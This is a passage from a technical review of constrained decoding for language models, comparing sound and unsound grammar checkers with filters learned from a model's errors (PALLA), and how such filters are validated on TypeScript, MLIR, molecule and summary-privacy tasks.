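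*Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026), a student study presented at the programming-languages conference PLDI, also argues that invalid programs "should be excluded entirely", but acknowledges that an overly strict checker makes models worse at following instructions. Cesario, who also co-wrote the larger paper, proposes reducing the variety of ways to write the same thing by changing the training data, the programming language or the design of the model.

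Kim et al. and Mündler-Sasahara et al. put soundness first, while Biagiola et al. recommend giving priority to excluding dead prefixes. They disagree partly because they use filters differently. The first two groups' systems restart after a rejection, but a token mask cannot go back. Mündler-Sasahara et al. accept that a mask therefore has to exclude dead prefixes, but add that wrong rejections under a mask can still seriously harm a model.

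#### The case for validity first

The guarantee of validity covers only programs that the model finishes. Biagiola and colleagues report that, excluding runs that went over a limit, the TypeScript checker led to invalid programs in 0.69 per cent of cases. But when they counted every attempt, the share of programs that compiled rose with the checker in only 9 of the 24 combinations, and it fell in all six that used Qwen2.5 32B. Letting this model write without the checker and discarding the few programs that did not compile would have produced more valid programs.

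The TOML results also support using sound checkers. Although the full grammar, which is sound, doesn't detect conflicting keys, it never did worse than no grammar. Without a grammar, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 102 invalid documents out of 1,000, of which 66 had conflicting keys. With the full grammar, 6.6 per cent of its documents were still invalid, but a TOML parser can find those afterwards. By contrast, two of the four unsound grammars made results much worse for at least two models.

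TOML is an easy case for a sound filter, however, because a grammar catches most of the errors. Most compile errors in TypeScript are type errors, and a grammar alone would miss nearly all of them. A fair test would compare the existing TypeScript checker with one that covers the whole language but misses some type errors. Biagiola and colleagues had no such checker, so their data show that wrong rejections do a lot of harm, but not how much harm missing some type errors would do.

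Support for calls to functions defined later would be a good first extension to the checker. Biagiola and colleagues argue that it cannot handle these calls token by token without going back, since a call may turn out to be an error only much later. But a model can always add a missing function before it stops. A checker could therefore accept the call to `isPalindrome` and block the end marker until the function is defined, just as a filter can block it until a summary mentions "time off". The checker would have to record how the program used the function, so that it could check that the later definition had suitable types.

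#### The case for avoiding wrong rejections first

Kim and colleagues and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did not compare their sound designs with unsound ones either. They justify their preference mainly by reasoning about restarts. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues do show that a tolerant checker can still find errors early. Their Rust tool reports undefined names late, but when it found an unrecoverable error, it did so on average a third of the way through the file, so the model could avoid writing the rest.

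Wrong rejections still do harm when the model restarts after each one. If Qwen2.5 32B had restarted whenever the TypeScript checker rejected its output, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.1, ten attempts would have produced no answer to 40 HumanEval problems. It would have avoided bad substitutes such as `isNaN` only because it returned nothing. A higher temperature would have made the attempts more varied, and might have produced a solution that the checker accepts.

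A particular model may also not need a strictly sound filter. The grammar without comments is unsound, but it did no measurable harm to any of the three models. Kim and colleagues describe a TypeScript filter that rejects any answer beginning with whitespace. When Qwen2.5-1.5B begins an answer this way, the answer is almost always an empty function that does not compile, so the filter rejects almost no valid programs from that model. But Gemma 3 12B often begins valid solutions with a blank line, and the same filter rejects most of its answers.

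#### Limits of the evidence

The TypeScript experiments cover short, self-contained functions and models of at most 34 billion parameters. Biagiola and colleagues chose models in the range where they expected constraints to help most. Stronger models make fewer errors on such tasks, so they have less to gain from a checker, but the 80B model's TOML results show that wrong rejections still affect large models. On harder tasks or in less familiar languages, where generated code fails to compile more often, the balance between a checker's benefit and the harm from wrong rejections could be different.

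Both experiments also used masks without restarts and counted every unfinished output as a failure. Longer limits would have let some of these outputs finish, though probably not those in which the model was repeating itself.

When the oracle is available, a user can avoid much of the conflict by using the checker only on second attempts, as Mündler and colleagues did. A wrong rejection then cannot replace a valid program with a worse one.

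## Filters learned from a model's own errors

PALLA, an algorithm by Kim and colleagues, builds filters from the mistakes that one model makes. It samples the model on one kind of task, collects the outputs that the oracle rejects, and has a larger model write short Python filters that recognise them. By contrast, the designer of a grammar or type checker has to cover a whole language, including rules that a given model never breaks. PALLA's filters can stop bad outputs during generation, and because each is a few lines of readable code, together they also describe what the model tends to get wrong.

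Learning filters from a model's errors can work only if the model keeps repeating them. Two other studies of generated code suggest that models do. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) sorted compile errors by cause and found that missing imports and incompatible parameter types accounted for most of them in every language it covered. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends a programming benchmark to more languages, found that the mix of errors is similar across models. But these categories are broad. Incompatible parameter types can arise in many ways, and a simple filter is useful only if nearly the same wrong text recurs often.

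### How PALLA works

The algorithm runs in rounds:

1. Draw a fixed number of outputs from the model.
2. Run the oracle on each output to separate the valid ones from the invalid ones.
3. Group the invalid outputs by the error that the oracle reports.
4. Show a larger model one group at a time, along with the valid outputs, and ask it for filters that recognise the mistakes in that group.
5. Validate each filter. It has to catch invalid outputs from its group and almost never trigger on valid ones.
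6. If a filter fails, tell the larger model why and ask for a new version. After a fixed number of retries, discard the filter.
7. Add the remaining filters to the set, and begin the next round by sampling the model with all of them switched on.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the larger model and ran three rounds. The grouping in step 3 makes the filters easier to write, because outputs that fail for the same reason often share a short piece of text. For MLIR, they assigned the compiler's first error message to one of eight classes, such as unknown operators or a wrong number of operands. For TypeScript, they used the compiler's first error code. A summary that leaked a name and a phone number went into the group for each. If an oracle returns only yes or no, all invalid outputs form a single group.

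The later rounds are necessary because filtering changes which errors are common. Without filters, 260 of 500 TypeScript answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B failed with the code TS1005, which usually means missing punctuation. With the filters from the first round, only seven did, but failures with TS2304, the code for an unknown name, rose from 23 to 51. That gave GPT-5.4-mini enough examples to write an effective filter for that error.

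Much of this rise occurs because the sampling loop replaces every stopped attempt with a new one. Whatever the filters let through therefore becomes more common, even if the model makes no new kind of mistake. If the first round had only reduced the TS1005 failures from 260 to seven, the other 240 answers would have grown to 493, and the 23 unknown names among them to about 47.

### Distributional soundness

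Each filter serves only one model, so Kim and colleagues judge it by how little of that model's valid output it would block. They do not require strict soundness because, as explained earlier, nobody can check it for every filter and oracle. Filters that achieve it also tend to be complicated.

The definition starts from the prompts that users give the model in one domain, such as TypeScript problems. Write Q(p) for the probability of the prompt p, and P(w | p) for the probability that the model answers it with the output w. Across the whole domain, the model writes w with probability

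P(w) = sum over all prompts p of Q(p) × P(w | p)

Let B be the set of valid outputs that have at least one prefix on which the filter triggers. The filter is distributionally sound within ε if

sum over all w in B of P(w) < ε

In the notation used for early rejection, the sum is V − P(K), the probability of all valid outputs minus the probability of the valid outputs that the filter does not reject. For a strictly sound filter, B is empty, so the sum is zero. Kim and colleagues set the limit at 1 per cent in their experiments.

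A filter learned from a model's own errors can be much simpler because it doesn't have to establish that no continuation is valid. It can instead rely on a sign that usually accompanies a mistake, as the whitespace filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B does. GPT-5.4-mini can also write such a filter from fewer examples. However, the filter rejects some valid outputs that the model being filtered would rarely have written.

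The loss can be larger than ε suggests, because ε is a share of all outputs and not of the valid ones. If only 16 per cent of a model's outputs are valid, a filter within a limit of 1 per cent can block up to a sixteenth of them. Suppose the oracle also tests every finished output. The distribution that the loop returns then differs from the correct one, P(w)/V, by

(V − P(K)) / V < ε / V

The difference here is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs. Kim and colleagues run their filters inside CARS, a sampler by Parys and colleagues that is no longer exact if it stores live prefixes. The bound limits the resulting error if one adds a final test.

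A small overall loss of valid output can also mean a large loss on a few tasks. In a collection of 390 equally frequent problems, the answers to any three have a combined probability of about 0.8 per cent. A filter that blocked every valid answer to those three would still be distributionally sound within 1 per cent, although the model could no longer solve them.

Kim and colleagues allow individual filters to be incomplete. One filter can detect bad operators while another detects unclosed brackets. Together, the filters only need to cover the mistakes that the model makes often. Writing filters for every possible mistake would amount to rebuilding the compiler, and most of them would never trigger.

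### Two learned filters

The filter for the undefined softmax operators searches for a line with these parts, in this order:

- a result name that begins with `%`, followed by an equals sign
- `torch.aten.`
- `softmax`, `log_softmax` or `logsumexp`
- a whitespace character

It accounted for about a third of all triggers when Qwen2.5-7B generated MLIR. The model presumably learned the name from Python, where softmax is an ordinary PyTorch function.

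This filter appears to be strictly sound for the compiler that Kim and colleagues used. The required whitespace prevents it from matching longer names that continue after a dot or end in an underscore. Silva and Elangovan show that the underscore marks operators that change their input in place, such as `torch.aten.relu_`. The filter also cannot match inside a comment, because MLIR comments start with two slashes and the pattern allows only spaces before the `%`. But the dialect takes its operators from PyTorch's list, so a future version could include one of the three names, and the filter would then reject valid programs.

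The filter is not complete, even for these three names. If the model writes `torch.aten.softmax(%4)`, as a Python programmer might, the program is just as certain to fail, but the pattern doesn't match because a parenthesis follows the name.

The other filter comes from the experiments on molecules, where it accounted for a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's triggers. Its whole test is this:

`smiles_prefix.count("C(=O)") >= 3`

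In SMILES, `C(=O)` is a carbonyl group, a carbon atom with a double bond to an oxygen atom. The filter rejects any molecule as soon as the model has written three of these groups. This makes it unsound as a filter for chemical validity. For example, it rejects `OC(=O)CC(O)(CC(=O)O)C(=O)O`, a SMILES string for citric acid that RDKit accepts.

But GPT-5.4-mini wrote the filter for a different oracle. Besides validity, Kim and colleagues used RDKit to compute QED, a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how much a molecule resembles known drugs. To get a yes-or-no answer, they counted molecules in the upper part of the model's own range of scores as good and those in the lower part as bad. Whether the filter is strictly sound for this oracle depends on the cutoff they chose. It probably is not, because QED combines several properties of the whole molecule and has no rule against three carbonyl groups,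 the number in the blood-pressure drug enalapril.

The filter also depends on spelling. Citric acid can also be written as `O=C(O)CC(O)(C(O)=O)CC(O)=O`, which the filter lets pass because it doesn't contain the text `C(=O)`. The filter works only if the model writes carbonyl groups in its usual way. Kim and colleagues say they are unfamiliar with molecular chemistry and chose this domain partly to show that PALLA needs no expert. An expert would have noticed both problems quickly, though neither matters much if the model rarely writes good molecules with three carbonyl groups.

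### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested five small open models: three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The table lists the four main domains.

| Domain | Task | Oracle | Outputs per learning round | Outputs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | write a function that compiles | `torch-mlir-opt` | 50 | 200 |
| Molecules | write a valid, drug-like molecule | RDKit, for validity and QED | 100 | 200 |
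| Summaries | summarise a personnel conversation without private details | search for the listed details | 500 | 500 |
| TypeScript | complete a function | TypeScript compiler | 500 | 500 |

For summaries and TypeScript, PALLA learned from five outputs on each of 100 tasks and was tested on ten outputs from each of 50 other tasks, so the filters had to work on conversations and problems that GPT-5.4-mini had not seen. MLIR and molecules have no such separate tasks, so only the outputs were new in their tests. The paper's appendix includes a fifth domain, SQL.

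Kim and colleagues left correctness out of the TypeScript oracle because filters learned from wrong answers would reflect facts about single problems and be of little use on others.

### How concentrated the errors are

Kim and colleagues measured how many errors the filters cover by applying them to invalid outputs that each model had generated without filters. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of these outputs that the full set of filters caught, and the second is the percentage that the three most active filters caught.

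| Domain | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 74.7 / 33.5 | 74.2 / 51.7 | 84.8 / 40.0 | 49.2 / 22.0 | 64.2 / 27.3 |
| Molecules | 44.9 / 16.8 | 58.1 / 35.5 | 46.5 / 38.4 | 59.6 / 48.2 | 74.3 / 62.4 |
| Summaries | 95.3 / 75.5 | 92.7 / 48.8 | 82.7 / 42.3 | 90.8 / 32.3 | 55.6 / 33.3 |
| TypeScript | 99.3 / 75.2 | 71.3 / 16.5 | 74.4 / 35.9 | 94.1 / 57.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |

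PALLA learned 20 MLIR filters for Qwen2.5-7B. Together they caught 74.2 per cent of the invalid programs (95 per cent confidence interval 67 to 80). The top three caught 51.7 per cent (44 to 59), about 70 per cent of what the full set caught. If each filter had caught an equal share, with no overlap, three would have caught about 11 per cent of the invalid programs.

Other errors are more scattered. Qwen2.5-7B's TypeScript filters caught 71.3 per cent of its invalid answers, but the top three contributed only 16.5. Llama3.1-8B's MLIR filters missed half of its invalid programs. The figure for Qwen2.5-14B on TypeScript is uncertain because the paper gives 74.4 per cent in two places and 43.6 per cent in a third. The paper's average across the five models fits the higher number.

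The filters that triggered most often show what the models get wrong. Qwen2.5-14B often gave the MLIR operator `torch.aten.addmm` the wrong number of operands, which triggered a filter 70 times. In TypeScript, the same model reassigned variables it had declared constant, which triggered a filter 645 times across 500 answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B put `import` declarations inside its solutions, which triggered a filter 543 times.

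These counts depend partly on how mistakes are grouped into filters. One of Qwen2.5-7B's filters covers various unsupported operator names. GPT-5.4-mini could have split it into a dozen filters, which would have made the errors look less concentrated. The trigger counts also include repeats, since a model may make the same mistake many times on one problem before an attempt gets through.

The catch rate measures only the share of invalid outputs that a filter catches, so a filter that always triggers would score 100 per cent. The rate also counts triggers on prefixes that could still have become valid, as long as the model later made the output invalid. A separate test therefore has to limit wrong rejections.

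### Results on TypeScript

The weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained the most. Without filters, 16.0 per cent of its answers compiled. After three rounds, with 132 filters, 70.0 per cent did. That is a gain of 54 percentage points, although the paper's abstract puts the improvement at over 60 per cent. According to Kim and colleagues, the filtered model does about as well as the unfiltered Llama3.1-8B, which has more than five times as many parameters.

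Surprisingly, the rate did not rise further. The filters caught 99.3 per cent of the invalid answers that the model wrote without them. Of 500 answers written without the filters, about 80 compile and 420 do not. Stopping 99.3 per cent of those 420 would leave three, so 80 of the remaining 83 answers, or 96 per cent, should compile.

A likely explanation is that the test demanded ten answers to every problem, however hard. For a single problem, let v be the probability that an attempt compiles and passes the filters, and m the probability that it is invalid and passes anyway. The loop returns the first attempt that passes, so the share of returned answers that compile is

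v / (v + m)

If m is 0.003 for every problem, 99 per cent of the returned answers compile on an easy problem with v = 0.3, but only 25 per cent compile on a hard one with v = 0.001. The filters may catch almost every bad attempt at the hard problem, but the loop retries until an attempt passes, and most of the attempts that pass contain errors the filters missed. Wrong rejections make this worse by lowering v. The loop that Kim and colleagues used has no final compiler test to remove these answers.

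The paper also reports how many of the 50 test problems each model solved at least once in ten answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 29 with filters. Without them, it solved 16 according to the main text but 13 according to the appendix. The appendix also gives the increase as 16 problems, which matches a rise from 13 to 29, so the main text may have mistakenly given the increase as the result without filters.

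Either figure alone shows that the filters did more than push the model towards trivial functions that compile and do nothing. Part of the gain probably comes from extra attempts, since the filtered model could restart many times before delivering its ten answers. The other four models each solved at most two additional problems, even where many more of their answers compiled. Their filters removed compile errors, but the remaining answers were often still wrong.

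### Results on summaries

For four of the five models, the filters significantly raised the share of summaries without private details. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, where 98.2 per cent of summaries were already safe. Only nine of its 500 summaries leaked private details, so the filter's catch rate of 55.6 per cent has a wide confidence interval, from 22 to 89 per cent.

Most of the leaks involved names. Only 36.8 per cent of the leaking summaries by Qwen2.5-1.5B revealed anything other than a name, and the share was below 25 per cent for the other models. The filters that trigger most often therefore match wording that introduces people. One triggers when "named", "called", "identified as" or "referred to as" comes before a capitalised word.

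This filter is neither sound nor complete for the leak detector, which checks only for the private values listed for each conversation. The filter rejects a sentence saying that an employee asked to attend a course called Advanced Excel, but the detector accepts it because the dataset treats training requests as information that a summary should include. The filter also misses the leaked name in "John asked for two days off", which contains none of the four phrases.

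The leak detector is an exact filter, but it works only on conversations that come with a list of private values. The learned filters make mistakes, but they recognise a leak by its wording, so they can also run on conversations that nobody has annotated.

An overly cautious filter could make summaries safe but leave them with little useful content. To test for this, Kim and colleagues counted how many permitted details, such as dates of leave, each summary contained. The average did not change significantly as they added filters. The wrong rejections therefore seem to have removed little useful information, perhaps because the model could usually express the same fact in other words after a restart.

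### Too few errors to learn from

PALLA has few errors to learn from if a model is already good at the task. Gemma 3 12B wrote TypeScript that compiled 95.0 per cent of the time, which left 25 invalid answers among 500. Grouping these by error code produced tiny groups. GPT-5.4-mini suggested few filters, and the surviving ones caught 4.0 per cent of the invalid answers. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar problem in SQL, with 48 faulty queries spread over seven groups.

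More sampling would help, but Gemma 3 12B would need about 8,400 samples to produce as many invalid TypeScript answers as Qwen2.5-1.5B did in its first 500 (about 420). Kim and colleagues suggest this option and learning filters for narrower tasks, but note that both would make PALLA use more resources. A filter also helps less when the model rarely fails, since discarding one answer in twenty wastes little computation if the oracle is available.

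In the molecule experiments, Qwen2.5-14B's outputs had an average QED of 0.745 without filters, and most scores were close to that average. The "bad" half of the outputs was therefore much like the "good" half, with no recurring mistake for a filter to detect. The filters raised the average by 0.008, which is not statistically significant.

Stronger models probably make fewer of the errors that simple patterns catch. *Multi-LCB* found trivial syntax errors mostly in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and almost none in models with 30 billion or more. All five models in the PALLA experiments have fewer than 15 billion parameters. But whether a stronger model still makes enough errors for PALLA to be useful depends on the task. In the Rust experiments described earlier, which included models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, about two thirds of the outputs produced without feedback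 failed to compile. These would give PALLA plenty of failures to learn from, but nobody has yet shown that the failures are similar enough to each other for short filters to catch them.

### Errors that change form

For Llama3.1-8B on TypeScript, one of the later rounds did not raise the compile rate further, though the rate stayed well above that without filters. The filters from that round stopped the errors they targeted, but other errors took their place.

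By the formula v/(v + m), a new filter helps only if it reduces m, the probability that an invalid attempt passes, by a larger proportion than v. Removing one common error from a hard problem may still leave many rare ones. If v is close to zero, the loop then makes more attempts and returns one of the rare errors instead of the common one. Kim and colleagues say it is unclear whether further rounds would eventually raise the rate or only scatter the errors more widely. Scattered errors are harder to learn from because there are fewer examples of each mistake.

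PALLA misses some frequent errors, such as Llama3.1-8B's use of the column `results.status`, described earlier. The retry step could in principle have produced a filter that waits for the next character, but it did not, and PALLA did not catch the model's most common SQL errors.

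## Testing whether a filter is sound enough

No program can decide for every filter whether it is sound, but a tester can look for wrong rejections using outputs that the oracle accepts. Every prefix of a valid output is live, so a sound filter never rejects one. The tester runs the filter on all prefixes of each output and counts the outputs on which it triggers at least once. A single trigger proves that the filter is unsound. If there are none, the filter may still be unsound, and the remaining doubt depends on how many outputs the tester tried.

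The filter for `results.status` showed that testing only finished texts can miss an unsound filter. One filter that Kim and colleagues learned for Qwen2.5-1.5B removes blank space from both ends of a TypeScript answer and triggers if nothing is left. A finished function is never blank, so this filter passes every complete valid answer. But if a valid answer opens with a blank line, the filter triggers as soon as the model has written that line. Checking the text after each character is the strictest test, because it covers every way of dividing the text into tokens.

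Li and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to time grammar engines. They fed each engine known valid outputs one token at a time, always continuing with the correct token, so that all engines would process the same text. The method also exposes wrong rejections, because an unsound engine will at some point block the correct token. SynCode did this so often that they left it out of the comparison.

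### The 1 per cent limit

PALLA, the algorithm that learns filters from a model's errors, allows each filter an error rate of 1 per cent on two collections of valid outputs. The first contains the model's own valid samples. The second comes from outside sources: 390 solutions for TypeScript, 1,000 molecules from a public collection, 388 summaries that GPT-5.5 wrote without leaking anything, 400 SQL queries, and a fixed set of MLIR programs. Kim and colleagues added the outside sets because some filters that were harmless on the model's usual output would have triggered on solutions that appear only after filtering changes what the model writes.

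The earlier result that sound filters leave the relative probabilities of valid outputs unchanged holds for each prompt separately, but filtering changes how much each prompt contributes. Suppose half the prompts pose an easy problem, for which 30 per cent of answers compile, and half pose a hard one, for which 1 per cent do. Then only one in 31 valid samples answers the hard problem. A filter that blocks half of the valid answers to the hard problem removes just 0.25 per cent of all outputs, well within the limit. But the sampling loop retries until every prompt has an answer, so half of the answers it returns are for the hard problem. A collection with one solution per problem also gives the two problems equal weight.

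An outside set can expose only the faults that its texts trigger. The whitespace filter passed validation, so either almost none of the 390 TypeScript solutions begins with a blank, or the check used only finished texts. The benchmark has exactly 390 problems, so the outside set presumably includes solutions to the 50 problems in the final test. The filters may therefore look slightly safer on those problems than on new ones.

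Outputs sampled with the filters switched on cannot replace either collection. They have already passed every active filter, so they cannot show where those filters wrongly reject valid output, although they can be used to test a new filter.

### What a clean result proves

Let r be the share of a model's valid outputs that a filter would wrongly reject. The chance that it triggers on none of n independent valid outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest r that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

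r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The table applies this to the sample sizes in the experiments, assuming no triggers.

| Valid outputs tested | Where the number comes from | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Qwen2.5-14B on MLIR, 27.5% of 50 samples | 19% |
| 80 | Qwen2.5-1.5B on TypeScript, 16% of 500 samples | 3.7% |
| 299 | the smallest number that gives a 1% bound | 1.0% |
| 390 | the outside TypeScript solutions | 0.8% |
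| 475 | Gemma 3 12B on TypeScript, 95% of 500 samples | 0.6% |

The 0.8 per cent bound applies to Qwen2.5-1.5B only if the outside solutions resemble what that model writes. A 1 per cent bound from Qwen's own output would require about 1,870 samples. Any filter is much easier to test on Gemma 3 12B because it produces many valid answers.

The samples are also not independent, because PALLA draws five answers to each TypeScript problem, and these tend to be similar. The 80 valid answers could come from as few as 16 problems. If they did, and a filter always treated answers to the same problem alike, the bound would rise from 3.7 to 17 per cent.

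Small samples reveal serious faults. The TypeScript checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested wrongly rejected 23 per cent of one model's compiling programs. At that rate, testing 20 of those programs chosen at random would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of exposing the problem.

#### One per cent of which outputs

Distributional soundness counts wrong rejections as a share of all outputs, not just the valid ones. If the filter triggers on none of the 80 valid answers in a sample of 500, that share is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which meets the 1 per cent limit. The filter would still meet the limit with one trigger, but not with two.

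However, the limit allows a loss of 6.25 per cent of this model's valid outputs. A validation step that only compared the observed share with this limit would pass a filter that triggered on four of the 80 valid answers, even though the true loss could be as high as 11 per cent of valid outputs. If the limit applied to the valid answers alone, even one trigger among the 80 would be too many. It is unclear from the description of PALLA's validation step which share it uses.

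### Rewriting a filter until it passes

These bounds assume that whoever wrote the filter had not seen the test sample. In PALLA, GPT-5.4-mini sees the valid outputs when it first proposes a filter, and PALLA tests every rewritten version on the same outputs.

Even without feedback, repeating the test with new filters makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. A filter that wrongly rejects 3.7 per cent of valid outputs has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test on 80 of them. If someone tried five unrelated filters like this, the chance that at least one passed would be 23 per cent. Feedback increases the risk further, because the new version can add an exception for the one output that caused the failure and still reject others like it. GPT-5.4-mini may also find a real improvement, but retesting on the old sample cannot distinguish that from an added exception.

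The remedy is to hold back some valid outputs and test the filters on them once, after the filters are final. Kim and colleagues evaluate the filters on separate problems and report how many outputs are valid and how many invalid ones the filters catch, but they do not report how often the filters trigger on valid answers that the model wrote without filtering. They could have measured this with little extra work, because the unfiltered samples they used for the catch rates came from batches that also contained valid outputs.

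### Testing many filters together

PALLA validates each filter separately, but their wrong rejections can add up. If each of the 132 TypeScript filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B may wrongly block up to 1 per cent of all outputs, the limits add up to 132 per cent, which puts no useful bound on the combined error. Only 16 per cent of this model's answers compile, so 17 filters just under the limit could block every valid answer if each blocked different ones.

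The outside set has the same weakness. A filter that triggers on three of the 390 solutions stays within 1 per cent, but 132 filters that each trigger on a different three could together reject all 390.

In practice, the filters' losses probably overlap, and many filters may block nothing valid at all. But to guarantee a total loss of at most 1 per cent, each filter's loss would have to be below 0.008 per cent, and confirming that for a single filter would take almost 40,000 valid outputs without a trigger. Testing the whole set as one filter is much easier. If none of the 132 filters triggers on 299 fresh valid outputs, the bound on the whole set's loss is 1 per cent, however the individual filters overlap.

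### Using a filter on another model

Testing a filter on one model's output gives little evidence of how it will work on another's. The whitespace filter rejects almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B's valid answers, but it rejects most of what Gemma 3 12B writes, including many valid answers. None of Qwen2.5-1.5B's valid learning samples began with blank space, so testing on them could not have revealed the problem.

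Kim and colleagues also measured how well filters transfer between models. For each domain, the table gives the average share of invalid outputs caught by filters learned from one model, both for that model and for the other four.

| Domain | Same model | Other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 69.4% | 24.4% | 0.35 |
| Molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% | 0.24 |
| Summaries | 83.4% | 68.1% | 0.82 |
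| TypeScript | 68.6% | 65.3% | 0.95 |
| SQL | 36.3% | 22.8% | 0.63 |

Summary filters transfer well between models because all five models mostly leak names, and do so in similar wording. MLIR errors differ even between models in the same family. The filters for Qwen2.5-14B catch 84.8 per cent of that model's invalid programs but only 11.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's. Llama3.1-8B's filters do better on Qwen2.5-14B, catching 45.5 per cent of its invalid programs, because one filter checks the number of operands, which Qwen2.5-14B often gets wrong.

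The TypeScript ratio is misleadingly high. Filters from Qwen2.5-1.5B caught all of Gemma's roughly 25 invalid answers, but only because of the whitespace filter. The other filters caught 56 per cent, so the two models share some errors, such as missing punctuation and return values.

Gemma raises the ratio in another way. Its filters caught only 4 per cent of its own invalid answers, which lowers the "same model" average, but 41 to 71 per cent of the other models' errors. Without Gemma, the ratio falls to about 0.8.

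A high catch rate on a second model can mean that the two models make the same mistakes or that the filter rejects nearly everything. Distinguishing between these requires the second model's valid outputs, so anyone who wants to reuse a filter has to repeat the soundness test with the new model. A new prompt also requires a new test, because a different instruction could easily change whether answers begin with a blank line.

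### Differential testing and proof

In differential testing, a tester runs a checker and the oracle on many strings and looks for disagreements. The strings need not come from a model, so the tester can target rules that seem likely to cause trouble. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *DConstrain* with 305 JSON schemas that their own constrained-decoding system could not compile. The schemas contained rules for combining alternatives, such as requiring a value to match exactly one of several descriptions.

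The grammar engine XGrammar compiled 298 of these schemas. For 124 of them, a limited search found a complete JSON text that XGrammar accepted although it violated the schema. One validator confirmed all 124 violations, and another confirmed 104. More of the schemas may be affected, because the search could have missed faults. The count does not measure how common such faults are among typical schemas, because Cao and colleagues had picked difficult ones. It also does not measure how often a model would write such texts.

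Two of the cases show why a disagreement about a finished text is not always a miss. One schema requires an object, but XGrammar accepts `0`. No JSON object begins with `0`, so it is a dead prefix and XGrammar misses it. Another schema requires a value to match exactly one of five types, including integer and number. `0` is invalid because it matches both, but the model can still continue to `0.5`, which matches only number. The prefix is therefore live, and XGrammar's mistake is to let the model stop there.

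Any confirmed disagreement is conclusive, but a search that finds none proves little. The formula for r does not apply to such a search, because the strings are not a random sample of a model's output. Geng and colleagues call a schema truly covered if the engine permits exactly the texts that satisfy it. They note that this is hard to measure because there are infinitely many texts to compare, and that proving it would take formal verification.

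A proof covers all texts. While proving a grammar checker correct in Lean, Bhat and colleagues found the lexer bug that let a model stop after `ab`. Running the checker on valid outputs could never have revealed this bug, because the bug made the checker too permissive. But a proof needs a precise description of what the oracle accepts, and it holds only under its stated assumptions. TypeScript, for example, has no official grammar, let alone a formal description of everything its compiler checks.

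A small filter can sometimes be checked exhaustively, which gives more certainty than testing it on any number of sampled programs. The softmax filter for MLIR, for example, depends on a finite list of operator names. A script can compare the filter's pattern with every name on the list to determine whether any valid operator matches in that version of the compiler.

### Measuring misses

Misses are harder to identify than wrong rejections, because no number of failed continuations proves that a prefix is dead. Testers can therefore collect live prefixes much more easily than dead ones.

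Kim and colleagues instead report how often the filters catch invalid outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B on MLIR, the filters let 25.8 per cent of invalid outputs through, but this is not quite the miss rate, because some of those programs may have ended too early, for example before a closing bracket. If every prefix of such a program is live, even an exact filter would let it pass. To separate these cases from misses, a tester would have to check whether more text could have repaired each output that got through.

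An oracle that tests finished outputs reveals misses, but it can't reveal wrong rejections because the model never finishes those texts. To detect them, a user can let a small random share of the rejected attempts run to the end and test them with the oracle. Any that turn out valid were wrongly rejected. If 299 independent attempts all turn out invalid, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of the rejected attempts would have become valid. This check uses the current model, prompts and full set of filters, so it avoids doubts about whether an older sample is still representative.

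## Prefix filters and grammar checks compared

Learned prefix filters and grammar masks can both act on a mistake before the output is complete. When a filter triggers, the model discards its text and starts again, whereas a mask makes the model choose a different token and continue. The table compares grammar masks with filters like those PALLA learns, used with early rejection.

| | Learned filters with early rejection | Grammar mask |
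|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for a finished output | no mistake that the filters recognise; validity only if the oracle also tests it | it satisfies the grammar, if the engine has no faults; it may still fail the oracle |
| Mistakes it stops | frequent mistakes of one model, including some that no grammar can express | every mistake that breaks the grammar, however rare |
| Valid output lost | in PALLA, up to about 1% of all outputs for each filter | none if the grammar covers everything the oracle accepts; otherwise all output that uses a missing feature |
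| Work per token | each filter tests one text | the engine decides on every token in the vocabulary |
| Tokens thrown away | the whole text of each rejected attempt | none, unless the output reaches a length limit |
| Setting up | samples from the model, an oracle and a larger model | a grammar, which usually takes an expert to write |
| Use with another model | a new soundness test, and often new filters | the same grammar, with new tables for a new vocabulary |

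### Undefined operators in MLIR

Kim and colleagues compared their filters with grammar masks on MLIR, molecules and SQL. The filters had the clearest advantage on MLIR, where 27.5 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's programs compiled without any constraint and 71.0 per cent compiled after three rounds of learning. The grammar performed poorly because it allowed undefined operators, which were among the models' most common mistakes.

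This was a limitation of that grammar. A dialect has a finite list of operators, so a grammar can include the list. Rath (2026), in *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining*, generated such grammars automatically from the machine-readable definitions that come with MLIR dialects. Each operator has its own rule that fixes its name and number of operands, so the mask blocks any name not on the list. Rath did not cover the `torch` dialect, but the same approach would presumably work there.

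Rath tested SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and added the constraints one at a time. The table shows the percentage of programs that MLIR's own checker accepted, for basic arithmetic and functions (200 prompts) and for the linear-algebra dialect (125 prompts).

| Constraint | Arithmetic and functions | Linear algebra |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| mask with the operator list | 44.5 | 64.0 |
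| mask with operators and their types | 45.5 | 73.6 |
| the same mask, plus a check of the finished program with up to five retries | 52.0 | 77.6 |

The grammars cover only some operators of each dialect, so they also block valid programs. On 25 tasks that required operators missing from the grammar for another dialect, StableHLO, the model produced three valid programs without constraints and none with them. Passing the checker is also weak evidence that a program does the right thing. Only eight of 22 accepted linear-algebra programs computed the intended function with the expected inputs and outputs.

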